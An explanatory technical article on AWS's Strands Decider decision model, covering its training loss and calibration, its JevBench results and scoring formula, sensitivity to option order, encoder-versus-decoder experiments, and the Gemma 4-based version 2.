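For training, the model needs examples with known answers and a *loss*, a number that measures how bad each answer was. Brooker's post on encoders compares designs by accuracy and by Brier score, so calibration was one of the things he judged them on. It doesn't name the loss and leaves the details of the design to his September post and the project's documentation. The usual choice for a head with softmax is cross-entropy:

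loss = −ln(probability of the correct option)

If billing is the right team for the ticket above, the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. If the right team is sales, which got 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. Training changes each score in proportion to the gap between the assigned probability and the correct value, which is 1 for the right team and 0 for the others. If the ticket belongs to billing, the billing score goes up in proportion to 0.20, and the other two go down in proportion to 0.15 and 0.05. The software calculates how the pointer head and the LoRA matrices would have to change to produce those shifts, and changes them slightly. It repeats this over many thousands of examples.

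Ordinary training with cross-entropy often produces overconfidence, even though cross-entropy, like the Brier score, rewards probabilities that match the true frequencies. Suppose 80% of tickets with a certain wording belong to billing. A model that goes through the same examples several times can memorise which of those tickets went to billing, then reduce its loss by raising its probability for billing from 0.80 towards 1 on each one that did. On new tickets, it has only the wording to go on, so it is still right only 80% of the time, but its stated probabilities are much higher.

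A common fix is *temperature scaling*. The developer divides all the scores by a number *T* before applying softmax, choosing the *T* that gives the lowest loss on examples the model didn't train on. With *T* = 2, the scores of 2.1, 0.4 and −0.7 become 1.05, 0.2 and −0.35. The probability of billing falls from 0.80 to about 0.60, and the other two rise from 0.15 and 0.05 to about 0.26 and 0.15. The scaling changes the model's confidence but not its accuracy, because the scores stay in the same order.

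One temperature can't correct opposite errors. If a model were overconfident on Japanese tickets and too cautious on English ones, any value of *T* that improved one group would make the other worse. A company with tickets in both languages could fit a separate temperature for each, using a few hundred labelled tickets. Strands Decider makes this easy because it runs on the company's own machines, but the method works on the output of any decision model. If the software returns only probabilities, their logarithms can be used instead of the scores.

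### What the model learned from

Brooker lists nine sets of questions on which he tested v19, the final design based on Qwen3.5. The table has no units, but the numbers look like the share of correct answers:

| Test set | What it contains | v19 |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | questions that require combining two to four facts | 0.882 |
| ContractNLI | claims that a confidentiality agreement supports, contradicts or doesn't mention | 0.873 |
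| Generated, from v16 | artificial examples | 0.857 |
| BoardgameQA | logic puzzles with conflicting rules | 0.820 |
| Adequacy, generated | artificial examples, balanced | 0.788 |
| Generated, from v18 | artificial examples | 0.777 |
| Adequacy, HelpSteer2 | chatbot answers that people have rated | 0.722 |
| HotpotQA, held out | questions that require combining facts from two articles | 0.719 |
| Short tasks, held out | brief decisions of various kinds | 0.647 |

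These test results also give a clue about the training data. Only two of the nine sets are marked "held out", which probably means that Brooker kept those whole tasks out of training. Any sound test uses examples that the model hasn't trained on, so if the label meant only that, it should apply to all nine sets. If Brooker did exclude just those two tasks, v19 probably trained on other examples from MuSiQue, ContractNLI, BoardgameQA and HelpSteer2, along with the generated material.

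Of the public datasets, ContractNLI already has the right form for a decision model, since each question comes with a document and three possible answers. BoardgameQA also has three answers: a statement follows from the rules, its opposite does, or neither. It gives the model practice with rules that override one another, which is common in company policies. HelpSteer2, from the chip-maker Nvidia, consists of chatbot answers that people rated from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. "Adequacy" presumably means whether an answer is good enough, which an agent might check before it sends a reply to a customer. MuSiQue's answers are normally short pieces of text, so someone had to add fixed options to its questions.

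None of these sets contains many of the decisions that agents make, such as whether to call a weather tool when the user hasn't named a city. A developer can fill that gap by having a large language model write thousands of situations with options and answers. But the large model's mistakes can end up in the training data, and the small model then learns to repeat them. A test set from the same source won't reveal the problem, since its answers contain the same mistakes.

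### Nineteen versions

The labels on the generated sets suggest that versions 16 and 18 each added a new batch of artificial examples, and that Brooker was still changing the data as well as the network late in the project. v19 scores lower on the version 18 batch (0.777) than on the version 16 batch (0.857), possibly because the later examples are harder.

It is hard to tell whether any single change helped, because two training runs of the same recipe can produce models of slightly different quality. The runs can differ, for instance, in the random numbers the pointer head starts with and the order of the examples. Brooker mentions that v19's results vary from run to run, and dismisses one small difference in accuracy on JevBench, a public test of decision models, because it lies within that variation.

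The variation matters more as the number of attempts grows. If nineteen versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best score would on average be about 1.8 points above the true level. A developer who kept that version would be wrong to credit its latest change for the higher score, which would probably drop on a fresh test. Training each version several times and comparing the averages guards against this error, and is practical with a model this small.

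### Fast decisions and general ability

Training a model on decisions can damage what it learned before. Qwen3.5-2B was trained on an enormous range of text, so it can make some sense of questions about wizards or restaurant reviews that no fine-tuning set covers. Heavy training on contracts and logic puzzles would improve its results on those tasks, but it could also overwrite some of that broader knowledge. This would be a serious loss for a decision model, because developers choose one over a traditional classifier so that they can ask about things it was never specifically trained on.

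The available designs differ in how much of the base model they change. Liquid AI freezes its base model and trains only the heads, with LoRA as an option. Freezing preserves the base model's knowledge, but the heads have to work with vectors made for another purpose. Training all two billion weights would allow the closest fit to the training data but carry the greatest risk of damaging that knowledge. LoRA falls between the two. It keeps the original weights and adds small corrections, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the corrections can still change the network's behaviour on every input.

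Brooker's figures suggest that v19 does somewhat worse on unfamiliar tasks, since its two lowest scores are on the two held-out sets. The clearest comparison is between HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which both require combining facts from several passages. MuSiQue was designed to be harder, yet v19 scores 0.882 on it and only 0.719 on HotpotQA. Training on MuSiQue would explain the reversal, but so could the question format, because a question with two options is easier than one with ten. The 16-point gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

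A better test would give the same held-out questions to Strands Decider and to the original Qwen3.5-2B, using the letter method from Tahir's home-made version for the original. If the original did better on some of them, the training had weakened the model's ability there.

Companies that fine-tune the model on their own data face the same choice. A company that trains it on 5,000 old support tickets will probably get better routing, but may not notice that the model has become worse at judging whether a tool call is safe. To guard against this, the company can mix other kinds of decisions into the training data and test the new version on questions unrelated to tickets. With LoRA, it can also store the weight changes separately and load them only for the ticket queue, so the released model stays unchanged for everything else.

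## JevBench and what it shows about the model

Brooker's nine test sets compare versions of his own model. To compare Strands Decider with other developers' models, he uses JevBench, a shared test from the website Benchmark Heaven, which ranks AI models by ability and price. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) gives the results of version 1.2, which the site scored on 20 September, five days after Jev's launch. The 21 systems in that run include Jev, a dozen models that work in a similar way and four ordinary language models. Strands Decider isn't among them because AWS released it eleven days later.

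### Four tiers and one score

The test consists of 534 decisions, which Benchmark Heaven sorts into four tiers. In the "judge" tier, the model assesses an existing answer to another question.

| Tier | Decisions | Weight in the Intelligence score | Jev's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 | 14% | 100.0% |
| Standard | 96 | 28% | 99.0% |
| Judge | 146 | 28% | 94.5% |
| Hard | 220 | 30% | 74.1% |

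The weighted average of the last column is Jev's Intelligence score:

0.14 × 100.0 + 0.28 × 99.0 + 0.28 × 94.5 + 0.30 × 74.1 = 90.4

Jev got 57 of the 220 hard decisions wrong and only nine of the other 314. Differences between the strongest models therefore show up mostly in the hard tier. With only 220 questions in that tier, Jev's accuracy of 74% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a model that scored 70% might be just as good.

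Benchmark Heaven also scores each system from 0 to 100 on calibration, speed and cost. The overall JevBench Score is the geometric mean of the four numbers, which means multiplying them and taking the fourth root. For Jev this gives

(90.4 × 82.7 × 83.3 × 52.0)^(1/4) = 75.4

The ordinary average of the four numbers would be 77.1. The geometric mean is lower whenever they differ, and it falls steeply when one is very low.

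Jev does worst on cost, although TypeSafe sells it as a cheap model. An average JevBench decision has about 950 input tokens, so at $0.042 per million tokens, 1,000 decisions cost about four cents. Several of the open models are small enough that Benchmark Heaven puts their cost at less than one cent.

### Why the most accurate model came eleventh

GPT-5.6 Luna, a text-writing model from OpenAI, had the highest Intelligence score in the run, and its calibration was also better than Jev's. It still finished eleventh of the 17 ranked systems:

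| System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Price per 1,000 decisions | JevBench Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | $0.040 | 75.4 | 1 |
| SemIf | 86 | 73 | 84 | 59 | about $0.022 | 74.7 | 2 |
| djev | 88 | 65 | 91 | 58 | $0.026 | 74.3 | 3 |
| Laya | 63 | 62 | 71 | 86 | about $0.0029 | 70.1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | $0.242 | 66.2 | 11 |
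| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | $0.594 | 57.8 | 15 |

The published cost scores fit a simple rule:

cost score = 10 − 30 × log₁₀(dollars per 1,000 decisions)

Each tenfold increase in price takes off 30 points, whatever the starting price. Luna costs six times as much as Jev, so it loses about 23 points, and the geometric mean magnifies the loss. Luna would have come fourth with an ordinary average, and both Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have beaten Jev if cost had been left out.

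The rule uses only ratios, so it leaves out how many dollars a customer would spend. Luna costs about 20 cents more than Jev per 1,000 decisions. Its Intelligence score is 6.4 points higher, which means roughly 64 fewer mistakes per 1,000 decisions on the benchmark's mix of tasks, at about a third of a cent for each mistake avoided. A company that makes 10,000 decisions a month would pay $2.42 for Luna or 40 cents for Jev, and should probably choose Luna. At a billion decisions a month, the bills would be $242,000 and $40,000, and Jev becomes much more attractive.

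Laya's fourth place is harder to defend. Laya scored 34 points below Luna on Intelligence but finished seven places higher because it is very cheap to run. Few companies would accept that many extra mistakes to save 24 cents per 1,000 decisions.

Visitors to the site can choose other weights. The "Emphasis on Accuracy" preset gives Intelligence a weight of 60%, speed and cost 20% each, and calibration zero. The same formula would then give djev, a model from the company Maisa, a score of about 81.5 and Jev 79.6. Maisa's documentation calls djev's probabilities experimental and uncalibrated, so dropping calibration removes djev's main weakness. Jev's first place depends on Benchmark Heaven's choice of equal weights, under which calibration counts for only a quarter of the score, even for users who rely on the probabilities.

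### Estimated prices and adjusted speeds

Benchmark Heaven couldn't measure the cost of running most of the open models because nobody sells them as a service, so it estimates what a large hosting company would charge. Errors in these estimates could change the ranking at the top of the table, where SemIf, an open model based on Qwen3.5-4B, is only 0.7 points behind Jev. SemIf would be first if its true cost were about a sixth lower than the estimate. If the cost were twice the estimate, its score would drop to about 72 and djev would overtake it.

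A pricing assumption can change a score by more than 20 points. The fast tier of a service called classifier.dev runs on Jev, yet it scored 84.8, more than nine points above Jev itself. (Benchmark Heaven lists it without a rank to avoid counting the same model twice.) The service costs $20 a month for up to 200,000 decisions a day. Benchmark Heaven assumes that a customer uses the whole allowance, which works out to a third of a cent per 1,000 decisions. A customer who makes 2,000 decisions a day pays a hundred times as much per decision, and at that price the formula would give the service a score of about 62.

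Jev's two entries received different calibration scores, 83 when Benchmark Heaven called the model directly and 78 when it went through classifier.dev. Classifier.dev may change the wording of requests or the form of the answers, but a five-point difference between two routes to the same model is a reason to give small gaps in calibration little weight.

The speed scores involve more guesswork. Benchmark Heaven sends requests one at a time from a server in Germany. Jev's median response took 0.65 seconds, including the trip to TypeSafe's servers and back. For demonstration servers and models that developers host themselves, the site doubles the measured time, because a server with a single user is faster than a busy one. It adds 0.15 seconds if the model runs on its own machines. Benchmark Heaven calls this an assumption. Servers slow down by different amounts under load, so a single multiplier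 can't be accurate for all of them.

Some entries also ran under conditions that didn't suit them. Benchmark Heaven tested one model on an ordinary processor, although its developer recommends a graphics card. Laya accepts only 512 tokens per question, so its software cut off the longer texts in the hard tier. openJev Verdict's developer hadn't published the weights, and the site ran weights from another project with an identical configuration file. The ranking is a fair guide to what a developer would have got by downloading these models in their first week, but a weaker guide to how good each design could be.

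If Benchmark Heaven tested Strands Decider the same way, it would have to estimate the cost and adjust the speed, so only the accuracy and calibration results would be worth reading.

### Third among 2B models, or first?

Brooker described building the model in a 28 September post, *Small Decisions: Engineering a Leading Model*. On 3 October, DoNews reported that Strands Decider ranked third among 2B-class models on JevBench for accuracy and calibration.

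Both can be true, because new competitors were arriving almost daily. One of them, Jeff, an open project that also has a 2B model based on Qwen3.5, was public by 29 September. Brooker's model could have led its class on the 28th and been third by the weekend. "Leading" might also refer to a different measure, or mean "among the best". DoNews gives no scores and doesn't name the two models ahead of Strands Decider or say how many were in the class, so it's hard to judge how good third place is. An AI model wrote the DoNews item, so third place is only the best available estimate for early October.

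On 4 October, Brooker reported that v19 scored 168 on JevBench and 162 on another test, which he calls JF100, but he didn't give the totals. The 168 looks like a count of correct answers, but it can't be out of all 534 decisions, because that would be 31%, far below every ranked system in the September run. It can't be out of the 168 easy and standard decisions either, because another of his designs scored slightly higher. He must have used some other selection of the tasks, so his score can't be converted into an Intelligence score and compared with Jev's 90.4.

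v19's JevBench score can still be compared with those of Brooker's other designs on the same tasks. One alternative beat v19 on seven of his nine test sets but scored only 153 on JevBench. His test sets, some of which resemble the training data, evidently predicted performance on other people's questions poorly. This is a good reason to use an outside benchmark, even one with a questionable formula.

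Jeff gives a rough idea of what a model of Strands Decider's size can do. technews (2026), in *Qwen3.5とGemma 4を小さな分類器にした「Jeff」の狙い*, reports a test on 4,599 questions from five public benchmarks and JevBench's hard tier. Jeff's 2B version scored 83.1 overall and its 0.8B version 79.1. Both did well on simple classification, scoring around 96 on judging the tone of financial news. They fell behind Jev and larger models on questions that need reasoning, including those from JevBench, which Jeff's developer attributes to their size. Strands Decider has about as many parameters as the larger Jeff and uses a base model from the same family, so it probably has a similar weakness.

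### 65, 113 or 153 milliseconds

Published response times for Strands Decider differ by more than a factor of two. Brooker measured a median of 65 milliseconds. DoNews reports 153 milliseconds for small decisions on an RTX 3090 and 113 on "general hardware", while Qatar Living reports about 115 on the RTX 3090. General hardware is unlikely to be faster than a dedicated graphics card, so DoNews may have matched at least one of its numbers to the wrong machine.

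Hardware could explain the whole range. According to technews, Jeff's 2B model takes 24 milliseconds on an RTX PRO 6000, a recent workstation card, and 60 on an Apple M4 Max, a laptop chip. That is a factor of 2.5, slightly more than the ratio of 153 to 65. Brooker doesn't name his hardware in his text, but a newer card than the RTX 3090 would be enough to produce his result.

How much a model's size affects its speed also depends on the machine. On the workstation card, Jeff's 0.8B version takes 22 milliseconds and the larger model takes 24. On the Apple chip, they take 28 and 60. Fixed overheads probably take up most of the time on the workstation card, whereas the laptop spends much of its time on the arithmetic. A developer who plans to run Strands Decider on laptops can't predict its speed from a test on a server.

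Response time also depends on the length of the text. A network performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each input token, so a model with two billion parameters needs about 0.4 trillion operations for a 100-token ticket and about 3.8 trillion for a 950-token text. Response time rises by a smaller factor because of overheads. Brooker notes that most of the prompts in JevBench and JF100 are short, so his median describes short decisions. A company that checks long contracts can expect slower answers.

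None of these figures can be compared directly with Jev's 0.65 seconds on JevBench, which includes network delay. Under Benchmark Heaven's rule, a model that took 65 milliseconds on the site's own server would count as 0.28 seconds, assuming the rule doubles the time before adding to it. Strands Decider would still be ahead, mainly because a local model needs no network connection. The difference between 65 and 153 milliseconds hardly matters for an agent that then waits several seconds for a large language model. It matters more to a company making millions of decisions, since halving the time per decision cuts the number of graphics cards needed by about half.

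### When the order of the options changes the answer

According to a note under the JevBench results, an entry called open-alternative-jev, which uses Qwen3.5-4B, scored 72% on yes/no questions about whether an answer was good. The score fell to 21% when Benchmark Heaven listed "no" before "yes" and changed nothing else.

Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 21% with the options reversed means that something pushed the model towards the wrong answers. If a model always picked the option in the same position, its scores in the two orders would add up to exactly 100%, and this model's add up to 93%. It was right in both orders on at most 21% of the questions, and reversing the options turned a right answer into a wrong one on at least 51%. Its original 72% came largely from the correct answers happening to be in the position it preferred.

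Benchmark Heaven comments that small models are very sensitive to the order of options. Strands Decider has half as many parameters as this model and a base from the same family, and it probably also receives its options one after another in a single input. It may be much less sensitive to their order, because AWS trained a pointer head to choose among options, and training on examples with shuffled options can remove most of a model's preference for one position. But a test with a fixed order wouldn't reveal the problem, so developers have to check for it separately.

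If reversing the order of the options often changes the top answer, the program can ask in both orders and average the results. Suppose "yes" gets 0.80 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The average is 0.60, and the large gap is a reason to pass the case to a person. With three options, three runs can put each option in each position once. This triples the computation but still takes well under a second on a local model.

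The wording of the question can have a similar effect. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, compared eight decision models on detecting unsupported claims, evaluating answers and choosing tools for agents. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the leading models were close in accuracy, but most of the eight flipped their answers when the question was worded differently. A developer can test for this with pairs of opposite statements. The probabilities for "the document supports this answer" and "the document does not support this answer" should add up to about one. If both are 0.8, something other than the document is affecting the model's output.

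### Public questions and private ones

Benchmark Heaven publishes JevBench's code, scoring rules and public tasks under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Outsiders can check the questions for errors and repeat the test, which they can't do with TypeSafe's own comparison of Jev and other models. But a developer can also inflate a model's score by training on the published questions. Testing many versions and releasing the one that scores best inflates the score too, even if no JevBench question is in the training data.

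Developers can tune a model to a benchmark without acting in bad faith. Jeff's developer reports results on the public hard tier, and Brooker compared five designs on JevBench. Anyone who looks at such results and then decides what to change next is tuning to the benchmark a little. This affects the September scores less than it will affect later ones, because most of the models were only a few days old.

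Keeping test questions private prevents developers from training on them, but developers then have to trust the test's maintainers. The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), an editorial on an automated news site, describes a rival leaderboard that had ranked 173 open imitations of Jev by mid-October. Its maintainers run private tests that make up 80% of the full score. Developers can't tell whether the tests' answers are right or whether the questions favour a certain design. A company can avoid both problems by making a private test from its own past decisions.

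### Tests by people outside AWS

Public tests of Strands Decider by outsiders are few and small, like the comparison of English and Japanese at the Tokyo session.

*Kiro Crewによる開発体験*, a November talk by Satoshi Kaneyasu, an engineer at the Japanese cloud company Serverworks, describes using the model to judge whether a product's end-to-end tests, which run the software the way a user would, cover its written requirements. Daly had given Jev a similar job in September. The task suits a decision model because a program can ask one narrow question per requirement. Kaneyasu doesn't work for AWS, but he has ties to it through its Ambassador programme for outside experts.

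He ran the test with Kiro Crew, an open-source program for managing AI agents that began as a personal project inside Amazon. Kiro Crew can use a decision model to choose which language model and skill should handle a request. Users can pick Jev, Strands Decider, Laya or one of a few others. Kaneyasu lists Strands Decider as needing about 12 gigabytes of memory and Laya about six. The first figure is surprisingly high, since two billion parameters take only four gigabytes at two bytes each, or eight at four bytes. The rest presumably goes to the software and its working data. A laptop with 16 gigabytes can run the model, but not with much else open.

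Anyone who repeats such a test has to choose the probability at which an answer counts as a "yes". The obvious threshold is 0.50, but Saha and Husain (2026) warn in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that using it without checking can waste much of a model's ability. They tested six decision models and adjusted the threshold for each before comparing them.

Suppose a product has 100 requirements, 20 of which have no test, and the model gives the 80 tested ones a probability of at least 0.8 of being covered and the 20 untested ones between 0.55 and 0.7. At a threshold of 0.50, it passes everything and misses all 20 gaps, though its accuracy is still 80%. At 0.75, it finds every gap with no false alarms. A benchmark that counts only the top answer would rate the model as mediocre, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. To find the right threshold, a developer needs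 requirements with known answers, and should set some aside to check that the threshold also works on cases that weren't used to choose it.

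## Changing the architecture: the encoder test and version 2

After AWS released Strands Decider 2B, a couple of people asked Brooker why he had adapted a text-writing model instead of using an encoder, the kind of network that programmers usually choose for sorting text. He compared his model with four alternatives and published the results on 4 October 2026. None of the four was clearly better. On 23 November AWS released version 2, which, like an encoder, interprets each word using the words both before and after it.

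### Decoders and encoders

Qwen3.5-2B, the base of the October model, is a *decoder*, a network in which later tokens can't affect earlier ones. A model that writes text has to work this way because it produces each token before the later ones exist. An *encoder* starts with the complete text, and every token can influence every other.

Suppose two support messages both begin "I charged it twice". One continues "and the battery is still flat", the other "by mistake, so please refund her". A decoder gives "charged" the same vector in both messages, because the vector depends only on the words up to that point. An encoder gives it different vectors, because later words such as "battery" and "refund" also affect them.

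Strands Decider can still tell the messages apart because it scores the options at positions after the whole complaint. But it has to work out the meaning of "charged" at those positions from a vector it computed before the meaning was clear.

The two kinds of network also learn differently. For BERT, an encoder from 2018, Google hid about 15% of the tokens in each text and trained the network to recover them from the words on both sides. A decoder learns to predict the next token at every position, so the same text gives it more training examples, and it can generate text once trained. Most of the money has therefore gone into decoders. Encoders remained the usual choice for classification because a classifier has the whole text and doesn't need to generate any, so ignoring later words doesn't help it. Brooker admits that his own design amounts to "abusing a decoder as an encoder".

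### The five designs

| Design | Base model | Parameters | How it processes text | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v19 | Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | decoder | the existing design |
| b1 | T5Gemma 2 | 1B + 1B | encoder, then decoder | adding an encoder at the same total size |
| b2 | T5Gemma 2 | 4B + 4B | encoder, then decoder | the same design with more parameters |
| e1a | encoder half of T5Gemma | 2.6B | encoder | dropping the decoder |
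| e1b | encoder half of T5Gemma | 2.6B | encoder with a mask | keeping the questions from affecting the state |

b1 and b2 use the encoder-decoder arrangement of the original Transformer, which Google researchers designed for translation in 2017. The encoder processes the source sentence, and the decoder writes the translation using the encoder's vectors. Google's T5Gemma models revive this arrangement. Brooker removed the part of T5Gemma 2 that predicts words and attached his pointer head.

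The mask in e1b lets the state's tokens influence one another in both directions. Each question can use the state and its own tokens, but it can't affect the state or another question. The software can therefore process the state once and reuse the result, as it can with a decoder. With a state of 300 tokens and three questions of 30 tokens each, e1b processes 390 tokens. In e1a, the question changes the state's vectors, so the software can't reuse them. It must either put all three questions in one run, where they interfere with one another, or process the state three times, which brings the total to 990 tokens.

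He also tried two purpose-built encoders, ModernBERT and the one-billion-parameter Ettin, but only with their weights frozen. Both did worse than T5Gemma for their size, so he didn't train them. This is weak evidence against them, because a frozen network can do badly on a task that it would learn easily if trained.

### Seven wins out of nine

The plain encoder, e1a, beat v19 on most of Brooker's own test sets:

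| Test set | e1a | Difference from v19 |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.948 | +0.066 |
| BoardgameQA | 0.884 | +0.064 |
| Short tasks, held out | 0.695 | +0.048 |
| Adequacy, HelpSteer2 | 0.761 | +0.039 |
| Adequacy, generated | 0.821 | +0.033 |
| HotpotQA, held out | 0.748 | +0.029 |
| Generated, from v18 | 0.786 | +0.009 |
| Generated, from v16 | 0.851 | −0.006 |
| ContractNLI | 0.864 | −0.009 |

The average lead is three percentage points. The largest gains came on puzzles and on questions that require combining facts, where reinterpreting an early sentence in light of a later one plausibly helps.

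On JevBench the order reversed, and e1a scored 153 while v19 scored 168. On JF100, e1a scored 158 and v19 scored 162. Brooker doesn't explain what JF100 is. If the scores count correct answers, the "100" can't be the number of questions, since both scores exceed it. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) mentions 231 public questions in a later version of JevBench. If Brooker used a set of that size and the scores count correct answers, v19 got 73% right and e1a 66%.

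Only the questions on which the two models disagree affect the gap, so we can judge its size without knowing the total number of questions. Suppose v19 alone was right on 35 JevBench questions and e1a alone on 20, which gives the gap of 15. With 55 disagreements, chance would typically produce a gap of about √55, or 7. A gap twice that size suggests a real difference. The gap of four on JF100 is too small to mean much, since chance would typically produce it with as few as 16 disagreements.

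Brooker takes the JevBench result as a sign that e1a generalises worse to unfamiliar questions, but his table gives some reason to doubt this. e1a led by an average of 3.9 points on the two held-out sets (4.8 and 2.9), compared with 2.8 on the other seven. If e1a had merely fitted the training material more closely, its lead should have been smaller on the held-out sets. JevBench may differ from all nine sets in some other way, such as the style of its questions.

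The masked encoder, e1b, did slightly better than v19 on JevBench, though by less than v19's own variation between training runs, and its calibration was slightly worse. On JF100, it matched v19's calibration but was a little less accurate. Since e1a and e1b share a base model and differ mainly in the mask, Brooker wonders whether using the question while processing the state is a weakness. Perhaps a model that can do so learns shortcuts that suit its training questions, whereas e1b has to represent the state in a way that serves any question.

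The most accurate alternative was b2. It beat v19 on JevBench in both accuracy and Brier score, and on JF100 it matched v19's accuracy and had a better Brier score. But it has about eight billion parameters, four times as many as v19, and a larger Qwen model might have improved on v19 just as much.

### Faster on short texts

The encoders had a median response time of about 35 milliseconds, compared with 65 for v19. The encoder-decoder models were the slowest. The encoders' speed looks like a strong argument for using e1b, which is about as accurate as v19, in an agent that makes dozens of small decisions in a row.

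The speed advantage of e1b shrinks as the text gets longer. e1b has 26 full-attention layers, whose compute grows with the square of the length. v19 has only six, and the compute for its other 18 layers, which use Gated DeltaNet, grows in proportion to the length. v19 is slower on short texts because the Gated DeltaNet layers have a higher fixed overhead.

With invented numbers, suppose v19 takes 60 milliseconds plus 10 for every thousand tokens, and e1b takes 30 milliseconds plus 5 times the square of the number of thousands:

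| Length of input | v19 | e1b |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 70 ms | 35 ms |
| 4,000 tokens | 100 ms | 110 ms |
| 8,000 tokens | 140 ms | 350 ms |

The real crossover depends on the hardware and software. e1b has the better median because the test prompts are mostly short. A company that sorts one-paragraph tickets would see a similar benefit. An agent that checks each step against a long record of earlier messages and tool results might be better off with v19.

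### What a cleaner test found

Brooker calls his experiment "hopelessly confounded" because he changed several things at once and can't tell which caused the results. v19 and e1a process text in different directions, but they also come from different companies and different generations of models. Google derived T5Gemma from Gemma 2, a decoder from 2024, while Qwen3.5 dates from 2026. Some of the base models, but not all, had also received instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Any of these differences could account for a three-point lead. Brooker left the encoder code in a separate branch and concluded that neither approach was a clear winner at this size.

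A better experiment would keep the model and training data the same and change only the direction of attention. StartLux, a company with its own family of decision models, did this with a four-billion-parameter model. Like v19, the model combines full-attention layers with layers that keep a running summary. StartLux let tokens influence one another in both directions in the full-attention layers and left the other layers unchanged, because a running summary moves through the text in one direction. Zhuang and colleagues report that this improved results by 3.0 points on 16 tasks of kinds absent from the later stage of training.

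The team also found that adding training examples of certain kinds of task raised scores by 8.6 points on those kinds but by only 0.3 points on others. The change of direction therefore helped much more with unfamiliar tasks than adding data did.

StartLux's design lets the question and the options affect the state's vectors, which is what Brooker suspected of harming e1a. The StartLux result is the stronger evidence of the two because the comparison is cleaner, although it comes from a company with a product to promote and covers only one model size. It also suggests that AWS could have kept Qwen and improved the October model by removing the restriction in its six full-attention layers and retraining it.

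### From Qwen to Gemma 4

AWS began using another base model before version 2. The Strands Agents blog lists a post announcing four more Strands Decider models built on Gemma 4 between the 1 October launch and the 9 November post about Amazon's ticketing system. Version 2 kept Gemma 4 and changed the design on top of it.

Google DeepMind offers Gemma 4 in five sizes: E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B A4B and 31B. The "E" stands for "effective" (Willison, 2026, *Gemma 4*). The two smallest models give each layer its own table of small vectors, one for every token in the vocabulary. Looking up a vector takes almost no arithmetic, so E2B runs about as fast as an ordinary two-billion-parameter model but needs more storage.

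The "A4B" in the fourth name means that about four billion parameters are active at a time. This model is a *mixture of experts*, which means it contains many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few for each token. AInauten lists 25.2 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active per token. The 31B model uses all its parameters for every token, which takes about eight times as much arithmetic.

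Memory use depends on the total number of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 31B model take up about 62 gigabytes and those of the 26B-A4B model about 50, far more than the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 3090. Storing each parameter in four bits would reduce the 31B model to about 16 gigabytes, but might make it less accurate or less well calibrated. Faisal reports that the much smaller E2B version of Strands Decider can run on an ordinary processor.

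Press coverage of version 2 doesn't give AWS's reasons for leaving Qwen. A wider choice of sizes can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5 also comes in many sizes. A plausible technical reason is the difference in the models' layers. Gemma 4 uses attention in every layer, so a developer can make the whole network work in both directions by letting each token attend to later ones and retraining. In Qwen3.5-2B, that would change only a quarter of the layers. Most of Gemma 4's layers also limit attention to a window of nearby tokens, so the computation in those layers grows in proportion to the length of the text, which avoids much of the slowdown that affected e1b.

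### What changed in version 2

Strands Decider v2 comes in five sizes, from E2B to 31B, under the Apache 2.0 licence. A developer can supply up to 255 options for a question, the same limit as Jev's, and can change them without retraining the model. According to Faisal, AWS also published the training data and training scripts. That makes version 2 much closer to "open source" in the strict sense, although Google's training data for Gemma 4 remains private.

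Faisal describes the main change as a change in how the model reads its input. Version 1 scored each option independently, while version 2 first processes the whole context in both directions. If that context includes the options, they can now affect one another. This should help with an option such as "none of these", which makes sense only alongside the others. It could also make the probabilities depend on the order of the options, so developers moving from version 1 should check for that again.

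Brooker tested the idea of working in both directions in October, but neither Faisal nor the other press report links version 2 to his experiment. It is also unclear whether AWS kept e1b's mask. If the question can affect the state, as in e1a, the software has to process a long document again for each new question. A developer can check whether this happens by timing one question about a long document and then ten about the same document.

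AWS trained version 2 on about 17.5 million examples. 杨 (2026) reports in *亚马逊发布 5 款决策模型，基于谷歌 Gemma 4 打造* that some of the training was specifically for long inputs and that results on images and video also improved considerably. The October model was a text model, so a company that wants to sort photographs of damaged parcels has a reason to switch to version 2 regardless of its text scores.

### A larger model and a better score

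AWS's headline figures compare the largest model of each version:

| Test | Largest v1 model (26B-A4B) | Largest v2 model (31B) |
|---|---|---|
| Six public text benchmarks, average | 70.0 | 82.1 |
| Decision Index, public part | 48.8 | 71.5 |
| DecisionPivot | 23.2 | 84.3 |

Faisal warns that the comparison isn't like for like, but describes the older model as having 26 billion active parameters, which makes the two look closer than they are. The older model actually has 3.8 billion, so it does about an eighth as much arithmetic as the new one. AWS changed the design, the training data and the amount of computation together, so its comparison has the same flaw as Brooker's. The scores show that the new 31B model is much better than the old 26B-A4B one, but not how much of the improvement comes from working in both directions.

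The Decision Index combines dozens of public benchmarks and adjusts the scores so that a model that guesses gets about zero. Zhuang and colleagues give Jev 58.0 on its public part and StartLux's own two-billion-parameter model 59.1. A model of the October model's size can therefore beat AWS's largest first-version model by about ten points, which suggests that size wasn't the main limit on version 1's performance. But StartLux used the public part to choose between versions of its models, and most of the tasks in that part resemble the company's training data, so 59.1 probably overstates how well its model would do on new kinds of work.

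The jump on DecisionPivot is the most striking. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on groups of nearly identical cases in which a small detail changes the right answer. In one pair, a product costs 476.80 Swedish kronor and the buyer wants the total with shipping to stay below 500.84. The answer is yes if shipping costs 24.03, which makes the total 500.83, but no if it costs 24.05, which makes the total 500.85. The main measure, *pair accuracy*, counts a group only if the model gets every case in it right, so a model that answers yes both times gets no credit for the pair even though it is right on half the cases.

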